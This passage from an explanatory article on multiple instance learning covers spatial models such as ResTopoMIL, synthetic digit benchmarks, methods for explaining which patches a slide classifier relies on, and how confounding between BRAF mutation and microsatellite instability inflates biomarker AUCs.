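A large drop is also hard to interpret. Shuffling gives each patch neighbours drawn at random from the whole slide, which rarely happens in real tissue, so a model may do worse partly because it has never encountered such neighbourhoods. The size of the drop doesn't measure quality either. With shuffled coordinates, PatchGCN still had an AUC of 0.970 on breast cancer, higher than ResTopoMIL's 0.951.

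### Clusters of digits

Researchers can't tell from real slides how much the label depends on arrangement, so Li and Su built two datasets of digits, together called Spatial-MNIST-Bag, in which they controlled that dependence. Each bag has 50 MNIST digits, each with a position in a 1-by-1 square. A pretrained image network turns each digit into a vector of 512 numbers.

In dataset A, a bag is positive if it contains a 9, and positions are random. If each bag held fifty digits drawn uniformly at random, 99.5% of bags would contain a 9, so Li and Su must have deliberately kept 9s out of the negative bags.

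In dataset B, every bag has one each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, plus 45 even digits. In a positive bag, the five odd digits cluster around a random point at least 0.2 from every edge. Their offsets from that point are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each direction. The even digits are scattered over the whole square. In a negative bag, all 50 digits are scattered.

The even digits vary from bag to bag, but Li and Su chose them in the same way for both labels, so the label can't be inferred from which digits a bag contains, though their arrangement reveals a lot about it. Two odd digits are on average about 0.09 apart in a positive bag and 0.52 apart in a negative one. An odd digit's eight nearest neighbours usually include three or four other odd digits in a positive bag, but only 0.65 on average in a negative one.

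The AUCs were as follows:

| Model | A: contains a 9 | B: odd digits form a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.998 | 0.505 |
| TransMIL | 0.995 | 0.532 |
| ResTopoMIL, both parts trained jointly | 0.991 | 0.684 |
| ResTopoMIL, trained in stages | 0.994 | 0.987 |

All four models can recognise the digits, since they do well on dataset A. But attention pooling has no coordinates, so it can't do better than chance on dataset B, no matter how it's trained.

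The same is probably true of TransMIL. It would arrange the 50 digits in an eight-by-eight grid, repeating the first 14 to fill the remaining cells. Unless the list follows the digits' positions in the square, digits adjacent in the grid are no more likely to be close together in the square than any other two. TransMIL's AUC of 0.532 may differ from 0.5 only by chance, but neither paper gives the number of test bags or the variation between runs.

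The jointly trained version of ResTopoMIL had the coordinates and the same architecture as the version that scored 0.987. It could therefore have represented the rule, but it scored only 0.684.

As Li and Su acknowledge, this failure isn't a shortcut, because no rule about composition works in dataset B, even on the training distribution. They suggest that the part of the model that handles composition fits noise in the training bags before the other part has learned to recognise the cluster. For example, the positive training bags might happen to contain slightly more 2s, and fitting that difference would be overfitting. The result shows that a rule about arrangement can be hard to learn from bag labels even when no easier rule works.

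### How composition can use up the training signal

Li and Su have a different explanation for real slides, where composition does help to predict the label. Suppose a model adds two scores, $f_{\text{comp}}$ from composition and $f_{\text{pos}}$ from arrangement, and converts the sum to a probability:

$$f = f_{\text{comp}} + f_{\text{pos}}, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}} .$$

The usual training loss for a bag with label $Y$ is

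$$\ell = -Y \log \hat{p} - (1 - Y) \log (1 - \hat{p}) .$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $f$ is simply $\hat{p} - Y$, the prediction error. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the position branch, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = (\hat{p} - Y)\, \frac{\partial f_{\text{pos}}}{\partial \theta} .$$

Training changes $\theta$ in proportion to this gradient, so the position branch learns little from a bag that the model already classifies confidently and correctly. Before either branch has learned anything, both scores for a positive bag are 0, $\hat{p}$ is 0.5 and the error is −0.5. If the composition branch then learns to give the bag a score of 4, $\hat{p}$ rises to 0.982 and the error shrinks to −0.018. The position branch's gradient from this bag is now 28 times smaller, even if that branch has learned nothing about arrangement.

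Models tend to learn composition before arrangement because every patch contributes to composition, whereas the relevant arrangement may appear in only a few neighbouring patches. A model's graph layers can therefore remain largely untrained.

The position branch loses nearly all its training signal only if composition explains almost every training bag or the composition branch memorises the exceptions. Suppose composition gives 95% of the training bags a score of 4 in the right direction and the other 5% a score of 4 in the wrong direction. The error is 0.018 on most bags but 0.982 on the exceptions, so its root mean square falls only from 0.5 to 0.22. The exceptions still provide a strong signal, and the position branch has the most to learn from them.

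The position branch's sensitivity, $\partial f_{\text{pos}} / \partial \theta$, can also change during training, and an increase could offset a smaller error. Li and colleagues therefore treat the equation as a reason to test another training method, and do not claim that models always learn composition first.

When both branches were trained together on the breast cancer and prostate slides, the size of the graph branch's gradient generally declined early in training. When the composition branch was trained first and then frozen, the graph gradient rose as soon as graph training began. But the recorded gradients also include the effect of an additional loss designed to make the model respond to position, so the rise doesn't show that the labels provided a stronger signal.

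### Training composition first

Li and Su designed ResTopoMIL to solve this problem. Its composition branch, which does not use coordinates, compares each patch with 32 learned prototypes, vectors that represent common kinds of patch. It assigns a share of the patch to each prototype, with larger shares for closer ones, and averages these shares over the slide. A small network then calculates $f_{\text{comp}}$ from the resulting 32 proportions.

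The first stage trains only the composition branch, for ten passes through the training data. The second stage freezes that branch and trains a graph branch for 30 more passes. The graph connects each patch to its eight nearest neighbours on the slide, and two graph layers combine the vectors of connected patches. The model averages the resulting vectors over the slide to get $z$ and calculates $f_{\text{pos}}$ from $z$. It predicts from the sum of the two branches' scores, so the graph branch is trained to correct the composition branch's errors.

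Freezing the composition branch stops it from removing more of the existing error, for instance by memorising difficult slides, but doesn't create new error for the graph branch to learn from.

The graph branch could still make its corrections by using details of appearance that the 32 proportions leave out. Li and Su therefore add a shuffling loss. During training, they also run the graph branch on a version of the slide with shuffled coordinates, which gives a second vector $\tilde{z}$. The loss is

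$$\ell_{\text{shuffle}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.3 - [\,1 - \cos(z, \tilde{z})\,]\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. A branch that ignores the graph produces the same vector twice and gets a loss of 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the similarity is 0.7 or lower. However, this only requires the vectors to differ. It doesn't require the difference to help predict the label.

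The shuffling loss is unusually well suited to dataset B. Shuffling a positive bag breaks up the cluster of odd digits and puts mostly even ones in its place, while shuffling a negative bag changes nothing systematic because its digits were already scattered at random. The clearest way to distinguish an original bag from its shuffled version is therefore to detect the cluster, which is also the classification target. Li and colleagues credit the training schedule with the improvement from 0.684 to 0.987, but they ran experiments without the shuffling loss only on slides. They also don't say whether the jointly trained digit model used this loss.

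The slide experiments separate more of the possible causes. These are the mean AUCs over five runs:

| Version | Prostate | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Composition branch alone | 0.9027 | 0.9486 |
| Frozen composition, then a network without coordinates | 0.9113 | 0.9597 |
| Frozen composition, then attention pooling without coordinates | 0.9289 | 0.9752 |
| Frozen composition, then graph without the shuffling loss | 0.9147 | 0.9762 |
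| Composition and graph trained jointly | 0.9299 | 0.9773 |
| Full ResTopoMIL | 0.9426 | 0.9838 |
| Full ResTopoMIL, coordinates shuffled at test | 0.9052 | 0.9509 |

Much of the improvement over the composition branch doesn't depend on coordinates. Replacing the graph branch with attention pooling keeps about two thirds of the improvement on the prostate slides and three quarters on breast cancer. The 32 proportions evidently leave out a lot of useful information about appearance.

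Staged training isn't enough on its own either. Without the shuffling loss, it did worse than joint training on the prostate slides and about the same on breast cancer. With the loss, it beat joint training by only 0.013 and 0.007, compared with 0.303 on the digits. Giving extra weight to difficult slides during joint training closed more than half of the gap on the prostate slides.

Li and Su also trained the model with random connections in place of the real graph, and its AUC on the prostate slides fell to 0.829. They regard this as strong evidence that the real neighbourhoods matter, but the score is far below that of the composition branch alone, which the model would have matched if the graph branch had added nothing. The random connections must have done harm, perhaps because the shuffling loss trained the model to separate two equally random graphs.

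Changing the trained model's graph at test time gives better evidence that the model uses neighbourhoods. Li and colleagues found that moving, rotating or rescaling all the coordinates together, which leaves the nearest neighbours the same, left the AUC on prostate slides at 0.943. Rewiring 25%, 50% and 100% of the connections lowered the AUC to 0.935, 0.924 and 0.907.

In a similar experiment on Camelyon16, tumour outlines made it possible to choose which connections to rewire. Rewiring connections across the border between tumour and normal tissue reduced the AUC from 0.973 to 0.921. Rewiring within tumours reduced it to 0.941, and within normal tissue to 0.950. The model's predictions therefore depend on the graph, especially at tumour edges, although this doesn't show that the model uses those edges as a pathologist would.

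ResTopoMIL had a higher average score than the best competing model on eight of nine slide tasks, but only four of the improvements were significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### A task with a known best score

Position can be useful even if the true rule doesn't depend on it. Camelyon16 slides are positive if they contain any metastasis, wherever it is. Yet Chen and colleagues found that adding position encodings consistently improved the MIL models they tested on it, and that a simple convolutional network did about as well as the best of them. Their explanation is that neighbouring patches usually contain the same kind of tissue, so the patches around an ambiguous patch help to identify it.

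Chen and colleagues also prove that knowing the positions can't increase the uncertainty about the label. The proof concerns the information available, which a trained model may not use. Their own network arranged the list of patches in a grid, much as TransMIL does, rather than taking coordinates directly.

Harvey and colleagues measured how much of the available information models use. In their Shifted Mean dataset, each bag is a list of 15 to 45 instances, and each instance has 768 features. Almost all the features are random draws from a standard normal distribution. In a positive bag, one particular feature has a mean of 2 in three adjacent instances, whose position varies from bag to bag.

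The value of a single instance does not reliably show whether it is shifted, because about 16% of ordinary instances have a value above 1 and about 16% of shifted ones have a value below 1. In a bag of 30, the sum of the feature over all instances is 1.1 standard deviations higher in positive bags than in negative ones. The sum over the three shifted instances is 3.5 standard deviations higher than the sum over three ordinary ones. The composition of a bag therefore partly predicts its label, but a model that looks for a run of high values can do much better.

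The advantage of this design is that Harvey and colleagues know exactly how they generated the data, so they can calculate the best possible prediction. For a bag of $S$ instances, let $x_j$ be the value of the useful feature in instance $j$. With equal numbers of positive and negative bags, the odds that the bag is positive simplify to

$$\frac{P(Y = 1 \mid x)}{P(Y = 0 \mid x)} = \frac{1}{S - 2} \sum_{u=1}^{S-2} \exp\big(2\,(x_u + x_{u+1} + x_{u+2}) - 6\big).$$

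The formula averages the evidence over every place where the run of three could start. Suppose a bag of 30 has three values of 2 and the rest are 0. The probability that the bag is positive is 94% if the three are adjacent and away from the ends of the list, and only 4% if they are far apart, even though the composition is the same.

Harvey and colleagues trained several models on up to 10,000 bags and tested them on 1,000. Even with the largest training set, maximum, mean and attention pooling had AUCs at least 0.04 below that of the best possible classifier, as expected, since they ignore the order of the instances. TransMIL's AUC was at least 0.03 below that of the best possible classifier at every training size. Unlike in dataset B, each instance's position matches its order in the list, so TransMIL received the information it needed.

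Smooth attention performed best. It makes the vectors of adjacent instances more alike before calculating the attention weights. Its AUC was 0.014 below the best possible (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.022).

Harvey and colleagues then set TransMIL's parameters by hand. In outline, the classifier gives the useful feature a weight of one and all others zero, and a convolution adds up the values of three adjacent instances. This version came very close to the best possible score. The architecture can therefore represent a nearly optimal rule, but training does not produce it. Harvey and colleagues suggest that better regularisation, meaning constraints that discourage overfitting, would help, and that an architecture that favours local patterns might too.

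It is less clear how much of the gap between the trained models and the best possible classifier is due to position. The trained models also had to find the one useful feature among 768, while the best classifier knows in advance which one it is. Harvey and colleagues made a version of the data with only one shifted instance, where neighbours are irrelevant, and showed that several models could match the best classifier. But they set the models' parameters by hand in that experiment too. Training the models on that version would show how much of the gap remains when position doesn't matter.

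The problem may be worse when the evidence is spread over more instances. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) adapted Shifted Mean to resemble brain scans, where each bag is a scan and the instances are its slices. Positive bags had 12 consecutive slices with a shift of only 0.5. Even with 10,000 training bags, TransMIL and smooth attention barely improved on taking the mean and remained at least 0.04 below the best possible AUC.

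Results on real scans were similar. Mean pooling matched or outperformed the more complex alternatives on four of six moderate-sized tasks. On a set of 21,744 CT scans labelled for bleeding in the brain, mean pooling reached an AUC of 0.920 after 21 minutes of training, while TransMIL reached 0.925 after more than nine hours. Nobody knows the best possible score on these scans, so the small improvement could mean either that slice order adds little or that TransMIL uses it poorly.

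The CT scans also have a label for each slice, so the researchers could check which slices the models weighted most heavily. They compared the learned weights with a fixed bell curve centred on the middle slice. The curve does not use the image, but it put 70% of its weight on slices with bleeding, compared with 55% for attention pooling, 51% for smooth attention and 44% for TransMIL. It also ranked the slices slightly better than smooth attention, with an AUC of 0.850 compared with 0.831. Bleeding tends to appear near the middle of these scans, so a slice's position helps predict whether it shows bleeding, but the trained models' attention weights did not make full use of position.

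## Testing which instances a trained model relies on

A misclassified bag often has more than one possible explanation, as did the row with a 5 beside a 3. Sorting errors by target and cue helps only if the test set contains the right kinds of bag. Researchers can instead make the bags they need by changing one thing in an existing bag. They then run the trained model on the changed bag and compare its score with the original score.

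### Four edits to one bag

Suppose a model calls the row 5, 9, 3, 1, 7, 0 positive. If the labels follow the rule "a 9 anywhere", the 9 is the target, and the 3 may be a cue if 3s usually accompanied 9s in the training data. If they follow Konstantinov and Utkin's pair rule, "a 9 beside a 3", the target is the two digits together, and the 3 is only part of it. Either way, the model may have learned the cue rule "a 3 anywhere" or the rule "both anywhere". The table gives the answer under each rule after four edits:

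| Edit | Row after the edit | A 9 anywhere | A 3 anywhere | Both anywhere | A 9 beside a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 9, 3, 1, 7, 0 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Delete the 9 | 5, 3, 1, 7, 0 | Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Delete the 3 | 5, 9, 1, 7, 0 | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Insert a 3 into the negative row 5, 6, 1, 7, 0 | 5, 6, 3, 1, 7, 0 | Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |
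| Move the 3 away from the 9 | 5, 9, 1, 7, 0, 3 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |

Each rule produces its own pattern of answers across the edits, but no single edit is enough to tell all the rules apart. Deleting the 3 reveals little about a model trained on the pair rule, because the answer turns negative under the right rule and both wrong ones. Only moving the 3, a one-digit version of shuffling the coordinates, separates "a 9 beside a 3" from "both anywhere". A model that accepts either digit would stay positive after all four edits.

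Real models give graded scores, so an edit may lower a score from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the answer. It's therefore better to record the change in score and average it over many bags. The edit also has to remove every instance that shows the same evidence. If the row has a second 9, deleting only one of them changes nothing under the rule "a 9 anywhere", and a metastasis on a slide can cover hundreds of patches.

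*Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) compares models with rules more systematically. It scores how closely a trained model's behaviour matches readable rules built from AND, OR and NOT. The method reliably recovered the true rules on synthetic bags and exposed hidden errors in a tumour detection task. Such rules can express "both anywhere", but they can express "a 9 beside a 3" only if adjacency is one of the features.

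### Bags unlike anything in training

An edit can have unintended effects. Konstantinov and Utkin's rows have at least six digits, so deleting one from a row of six produces a length that never occurred in training. Deletion can also make a row positive without adding a target, because it brings the neighboring digits together. For example, removing the 1 from 9, 1, 3, 7 puts the 9 beside the 3.

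An ordinary classifier expects a fixed number of inputs, so a researcher who removes one has to retrain the model or fill the gap with other data, which may look unrealistic. Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, argue that MIL models mostly avoid this problem because they accept bags of any size. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, go further and say that removing patches doesn't take a bag outside the training distribution.

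A model can accept a bag unlike any it trained on. In Raff and Holt's presence test, for example, every training bag contains either a target or poison. Deleting the poison from a negative bag leaves a bag with neither, and the training data don't determine how a model will score it.

In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict human papillomavirus (HPV) infection from slides of head and neck tumours, using bags of 2,048 patches. The model gave one infected patient's slide a score close to 0, but when they passed each patch from that slide through the model as a bag of its own, every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The researchers suggest that bags of one patch may be uninformative for this task.

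Matched replacement reduces the problem. A researcher can replace the 9 with an ordinary digit, such as a 6, instead of deleting it. This keeps the row the same length and the other digits in the same positions. On a slide, the replacement can be ordinary tissue from the same slide, so that the stain and scanner stay the same. Replacing an irrelevant instance in the same way provides a control. If replacing the 9 lowers the score by 0.50 and replacing the 7 lowers it by 0.03, then about 0.47 of the drop is due to losing the 9. Trying several replacements is useful because the model might respond to some of them, such as a 4, as if they were a 9.

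Early and colleagues' worry about unrealistic data still applies to some extent. A patch of normal tissue in the middle of a tumour has unusual neighbours, which matters for a model that uses a graph. And if the cue accompanied the target in every training bag, even a carefully edited bag with only one of them is new to the model. The edit then shows how the model extends its rule to such bags, which is still useful to know if they will turn up in practice.

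### What an attention weight leaves out

Editing also requires some idea of which instances the model might rely on. A slide has thousands of patches, and researchers commonly look for the important ones on a heatmap of attention weights. Ilse and colleagues presented attention pooling as a way to improve accuracy without sacrificing interpretability. But training adjusts the attention weights only to classify bags well, and *GCE-MIL* (2026) argues that reusing them as evidence confuses two different objectives.

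A little algebra shows what is missing. Suppose the classifier after pooling is linear, and let $g_k$ be the score that a bag containing only instance $k$ would get. The bag's score is then $F = \sum_k a_k g_k$, an average weighted by attention. Chraki and colleagues, in *CAR-MIL*, calculate how $F$ responds to $s_k$, the raw attention score that determines the weight $a_k$:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_k} = a_k\,(g_k - F).$$

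The effect depends on the weight and on how far the instance's own score is from the bag's. Deleting the instance has a similar effect. The other weights grow by a factor of $1/(1 - a_k)$ to fill its place, so the score falls by

$$F - F_{-k} = \frac{a_k}{1 - a_k}\,(g_k - F).$$

Here is a bag of three instances with a score of 2:

| Instance | Attention weight $a_k$ | Own score $g_k$ | Contribution $a_k g_k$ | Change in bag score if deleted |
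|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | −1.7 |
| C | 0.2 | −4 | −0.8 | +1.5 |

Instance A has the highest weight, but deleting it leaves the bag's score unchanged because A's own score equals the bag's. B raises the bag's score and C lowers it. A heatmap of the weights would show A as the brightest and B and C as dimmer, without showing that B and C have opposite effects.

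The weights are also weak evidence of how instances depend on one another. In plain attention pooling, a 3 gets the same raw attention whether or not the bag contains a 9. In models that mix neighbouring vectors before pooling, a high weight on a 9 may be due to the 3 beside it.

### Digits with known roles

To measure how much this matters, researchers need bags in which the role of every instance is known. Early and colleagues introduced one such dataset, now usually called Four Bags, in which only the digits 8 and 9 affect the label. Bags with neither digit are class 0, those with an 8 but no 9 are class 1, those with a 9 but no 8 are class 2, and those with both are class 3. An 8 therefore supports classes 1 and 3 and opposes classes 0 and 2.

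Hense and colleagues added Adjacent Pairs, in which a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive numbers between 0 and 4, such as 3 and 4, in any position. How a digit affects the label therefore depends on the other digits in the bag.

The test ranks the digits in a bag from the highest explanation score to the lowest. Precision is the share of digits above a cut-off that really support the class, and recall is the share of supporting digits that are above it. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 if all the supporting digits come first. A two-sided score averages this area with the same measure for opposing digits, which should come last.

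Chraki and colleagues reported these baselines when they tested a new way to train attention:

| Model and explanation | Four Bags: bag AUC | Supporting | Two-sided | Adjacent Pairs: bag AUC | Supporting | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.306 | 0.312 | – | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Attention pooling, attention weights | 0.991 | 0.868 | 0.531 | 0.857 | 0.769 | 0.615 |
| Attention pooling, each instance alone | 0.991 | 0.879 | 0.877 | 0.857 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
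| Additive model, instance scores | 0.970 | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.810 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| TransMIL, attention weights | 0.995 | 0.816 | 0.519 | 0.946 | 0.815 | 0.617 |

The additive model scores each instance separately, after weighting it by attention, and adds up the results.

On Four Bags, attention pooling classifies almost every bag correctly, and its weights are fairly good at finding supporting digits. But its two-sided score of 0.531 is the average of the scores for supporting and opposing digits, so the score for opposing digits must be only about 0.19, well below the 0.32 expected from random scores. Attention does worse than chance on opposing digits because it gives them high weights too. In a bag with an 8 and a 9, the 9 opposes class 1 but supports class 3, and attention gives it a single weight for both classes. Passing each digit through the same trained model by itself gives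 a separate score for each class, which raises the two-sided score to 0.877.

These numbers measure agreement with the digits' true roles rather than with the model, so even a perfectly accurate map of a model that follows a cue would score badly. This is hardly a concern on Four Bags, because a model with an AUC of 0.991 has almost certainly learned to use the 8s and 9s. On Adjacent Pairs, attention pooling had a bag AUC of only 0.857, so some of the mismatch may come from the model's mistakes.

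Chraki and colleagues' results on Camelyon16 slides are open to the same doubt. Attention pooling had a slide AUC of 0.987, and its weights scored 0.932 at finding tumour patches. TransMIL had a higher slide AUC, 0.999, but its weights scored only 0.282. Either TransMIL relied heavily on patches outside the tumours or its attention weights poorly reflect which patches it used, and an attention map alone can't show which is true.

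### Sampling smaller bags

Early and colleagues distinguish between which instances matter to a prediction and what outcome each of them supports. Attention can show only the first. They propose several methods that show both and require only the model's scores.

The simplest method, called Single, runs the model on each instance alone, as in the table above. One Removed deletes each instance in turn and records how much the score falls. Both can fail when instances interact. For example, suppose a bag contains two 8s and one 9, and a perfect model gives class 3 a score of 1 if both kinds of digit are present and 0 otherwise. No digit alone can make a bag class 3, so Single gives all of them 0. One Removed gives the 9 a score of 1 but each 8 a score of 0, because the other 8 is still in the bag.

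Their main method, MILLI, samples many sub-bags, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\hat{F}(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k z_k .$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if instance $k$ is in the sub-bag and 0 if it isn't, and $\phi_k$ is the instance's importance for the class. If all eight sub-bags of the example have equal weight, the 9 gets an importance of 0.75 and each of the two 8s gets 0.25.

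A bag of 30 instances has over a billion sub-bags, so the choice of which ones to sample matters. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that fit the same kind of formula, treat all sub-bags of the same size as equally important. MILLI first ranks the instances with Single, then uses this ranking to set how often it includes each instance and how much weight it gives each sub-bag.

The researchers scored the rankings from 0 to 1 against the digits' true roles on Four Bags, with the top of the ranking counting most. For an attention pooling model, the attention weights scored 0.750, Single 0.778, One Removed 0.809 and MILLI 0.917. Averaged over the types of model they tested, MILLI scored 0.942 and the models' built-in explanations 0.630.

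Early and colleagues also deleted instances in order of importance and compared the resulting drop in the score with the drop for a random order. MILLI lost its advantage over the simpler methods on this test. With attention pooling, it scored 0.181, compared with 0.183 for the average of Single and One Removed. They explain that the test gives equal weight to the whole ranking, while MILLI improves only the top of it. The attention weights scored 0.002, about the same as a random order.

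MILLI isn't always the best choice. On images of colon tissue, where one cell of the right type makes a bag positive and cells don't interact, it scored 0.786 and Single scored 0.823. The computation it needs also grows with the square of the bag size, and Hense and colleagues consider it infeasible for slides with 10,000 patches.

Importances don't determine the rule, even when they are computed from every sub-bag. For a bag with one 9 and one 3, the formula gives each digit an importance of 0.5 under both "both anywhere" and "either anywhere". Only the constant $\phi_0$ differs, at −0.25 for "both" and 0.25 for "either". Deleting one digit also distinguishes the two rules.

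Results from sub-bags are also easier to interpret for some rules than for others. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) bases its guarantees on the assumption that a bag is positive if and only if some subset of it would be positive alone. The pair rule satisfies this assumption if the sub-bags preserve which digits were neighbours. Konstantinov and Utkin's lone-9 rule doesn't, because a sub-bag containing only a 9 is positive but becomes negative when the neighbouring 3 is put back.

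### Tracing a score back to the patches

Hense and colleagues wanted an explanation method that is fast enough for slides and can show evidence on both sides. They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. If $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $r_j$ is the relevance already assigned to unit $j$, then

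$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, r_j .$$

A patch's score is the relevance that reaches it, which is positive if the patch supports the class and negative if it opposes the class. The method treats the attention weights as constants, so for attention pooling with a linear classifier, a patch's score is its contribution, $a_k g_k$.

In the bag of three instances, LRP would give A a score of 1.0, although deleting A has no effect. A supplies half of the bag's score, but if it were absent, its weight would shift to B and C, and the total would stay the same. An LRP map therefore shows how much each instance contributed to the score, but finding out what the model would do without an instance requires editing the bag.

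On the digit bags, LRP had higher two-sided scores than attention and usually higher than the other methods:

| Dataset and model | Attention | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Bags, attention pooling | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Four Bags, TransMIL | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Adjacent Pairs, attention pooling | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Adjacent Pairs, TransMIL | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

LRP's advantage over Single is modest here, but it was much larger for TransMIL on a harder task, predicting from lung cancer slides whether the tumour had a TP53 mutation. Hense and colleagues removed patches from most to least relevant and averaged the model's score for the predicted class over the removals, so a lower value means a better ranking. The average was 0.24 for LRP, 0.64 for attention, 0.73 for Single and 0.94 for a random order.

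The LRP map also helped to explain the infected patient's slide that the model had scored close to 0. It showed evidence for HPV at the border of the tumour and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found a higher density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, at the border. Lymphocytes often accompany HPV infection in such tumours but don't define it. The model may therefore have been relying on them. Whether they are a contextual cue or a legitimate sign of the infection depends on what one takes the true rule to be, which a heatmap can't determine.

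Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues later tested six explanation methods on 60 combinations of ten datasets, two encoders and three types of MIL model. They removed each slide's patches in steps of 1%, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second.

Single had a slightly better average rank than LRP overall (1.8 versus 2.1), but LRP was best for transformer models. Attention was almost always substantially worse than both and fell into the same group as random scores. This agrees with the 2024 results about attention, but not with the idea that LRP is always better. The test may have favored Single, because when the least relevant patches are removed first, the last bags contain only a few top-ranked patches, much like the tiny bags that Single uses.

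A map can also measure reliance on context if someone has outlined the target. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) compared the relevance outside and inside the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects in photographs. Most of the relevance was inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, but context played a much larger role for some other categories. Relevance outside the box isn't necessarily a shortcut, because surroundings can contain real evidence, but researchers can use it to decide where to edit.

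### Significance tests for attended patches

Attention can also pick out patches that look no different from normal tissue. To check for this, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, take each patch with high attention and find the most similar patches in a reference set of normal tissue. They choose the most central of these and test whether the high-attention patch differs from the chosen patch by more than random noise.

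An ordinary significance test would be invalid here because it assumes that someone chose both patches before looking at the data. The model chose one of them for its high attention, which favours patches that look unusual by chance and can produce too many false alarms. A search chose the other for its similarity, which makes the distance between them smaller and can produce too few. Selective inference corrects for this by calculating the p-value under the condition that the data had led to the same choices:

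$$p = P\big(T \ge t \,\big|\, \text{same attention result, same reference}\big),$$

where $T$ is the distance between the patches if they differ only by noise, and $t$ is the distance observed. The full calculation also holds fixed the direction of the difference and all the data that don't affect it, and assumes normally distributed noise of known size.

The correction matters most when selection is strict. In simulations where only one normal instance in 10,000 would pass the attention threshold, the ordinary test had a false-alarm rate far above the nominal 5%, while the corrected test stayed close to 5%.

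On Camelyon16, Hashimoto and colleagues tested 30 normal slides and nine with large metastases. The corrected test found a significant difference for 3.7% of 297 attended patches on the normal slides and 57.0% of 1,962 on the tumour slides. With a standard Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of possible choices, the figures were 0% and 11.7%. The 57.0% covers every attended patch on the tumour slides, whether or not it contained tumour, so it isn't a tumour detection rate. The test could not distinguish the other 43% of these patches from similar normal tissue, although a heatmap would have highlighted them.

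A significant patch can still be a shortcut cue, because the test compares how two patches look and doesn't measure whether the prediction depends on either. Inflamed tissue beside a tumour, or ink from a pathologist's pen, could differ significantly from every normal reference patch and still be irrelevant to the true rule. Conversely, if the reference slides contain the same cue, a patch showing it will closely match its reference and probably won't be significant, even if the model relies entirely on that cue.

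Hashimoto and colleagues also limited differences in staining and preparation by using slides from only one of the dataset's two medical centres, so their results don't show how the test performs when a cue comes from the hospital. To find out whether the model's prediction depends on a significant patch, you still have to replace the patch and run the model again.

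## What happens when the context changes

Hospitals treat different mixes of patients and prepare their slides differently, so a cue that accompanies a diagnosis in one place may not do so in another. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Muhammad Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick examined how much this affects slide classifiers, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

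The classifiers predict biomarkers, molecular features of a tumour (such as a mutated gene) that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally measure them directly, but a model that could infer them from an ordinary stained slide would be cheaper and faster.

### BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability

Some colorectal cancers have a mutation in the gene BRAF, and some have microsatellite instability (MSI), meaning the tumour can no longer repair certain copying errors in its DNA. Tumours with MSI often look distinctive. In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) describe solid sheets of tumour cells, mucus and large numbers of immune cells. BRAF mutations have subtler visible effects, some of which, such as mucus, are also signs of MSI.

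The two changes often occur together for a biological reason. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, the BRAF mutation V600E frequently leads to chemical changes that switch off many genes. If one of these is the repair gene MLH1, the tumour develops MSI. But MSI can also come from Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition in which BRAF mutations are uncommon, and some tumours have the mutation without MSI. Raju and Bameta (2026), in *State-Aware Interaction MIL for Rare Joint Molecular Phenotype Prediction in Colorectal Cancer*, give the numbers for 443 patients:

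| | MSI | No MSI |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutation | 30 | 11 |
| No BRAF mutation | 27 | 375 |

Suppose a model recognises MSI perfectly but can't detect any sign of a BRAF mutation, and predicts a mutation whenever it finds MSI. It flags 30 of the 41 tumours with the mutation and 27 of the 402 without it, so its AUC for BRAF is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{41} + \frac{375}{402}\right) \approx 0.83 .$$

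The review lists published AUCs of 0.79 and 0.86 for models that predict BRAF mutation. Those models used other groups of patients, but a model could evidently reach similar scores without detecting the mutation.

The score is high because most pairs of a tumour with the mutation and a tumour without it also differ in MSI:

| Tumour with the mutation | Tumour without it | Share of pairs | Result for the MSI detector |
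|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | No MSI | 68.3% | Always right |
| MSI | MSI | 4.9% | A guess |
| No MSI | No MSI | 25.0% | A guess |
| No MSI | MSI | 1.8% | Always wrong |

If the researcher looks only at tumours with MSI, or only at tumours without it, the model's AUC drops to 0.5.

### Scores within subgroups

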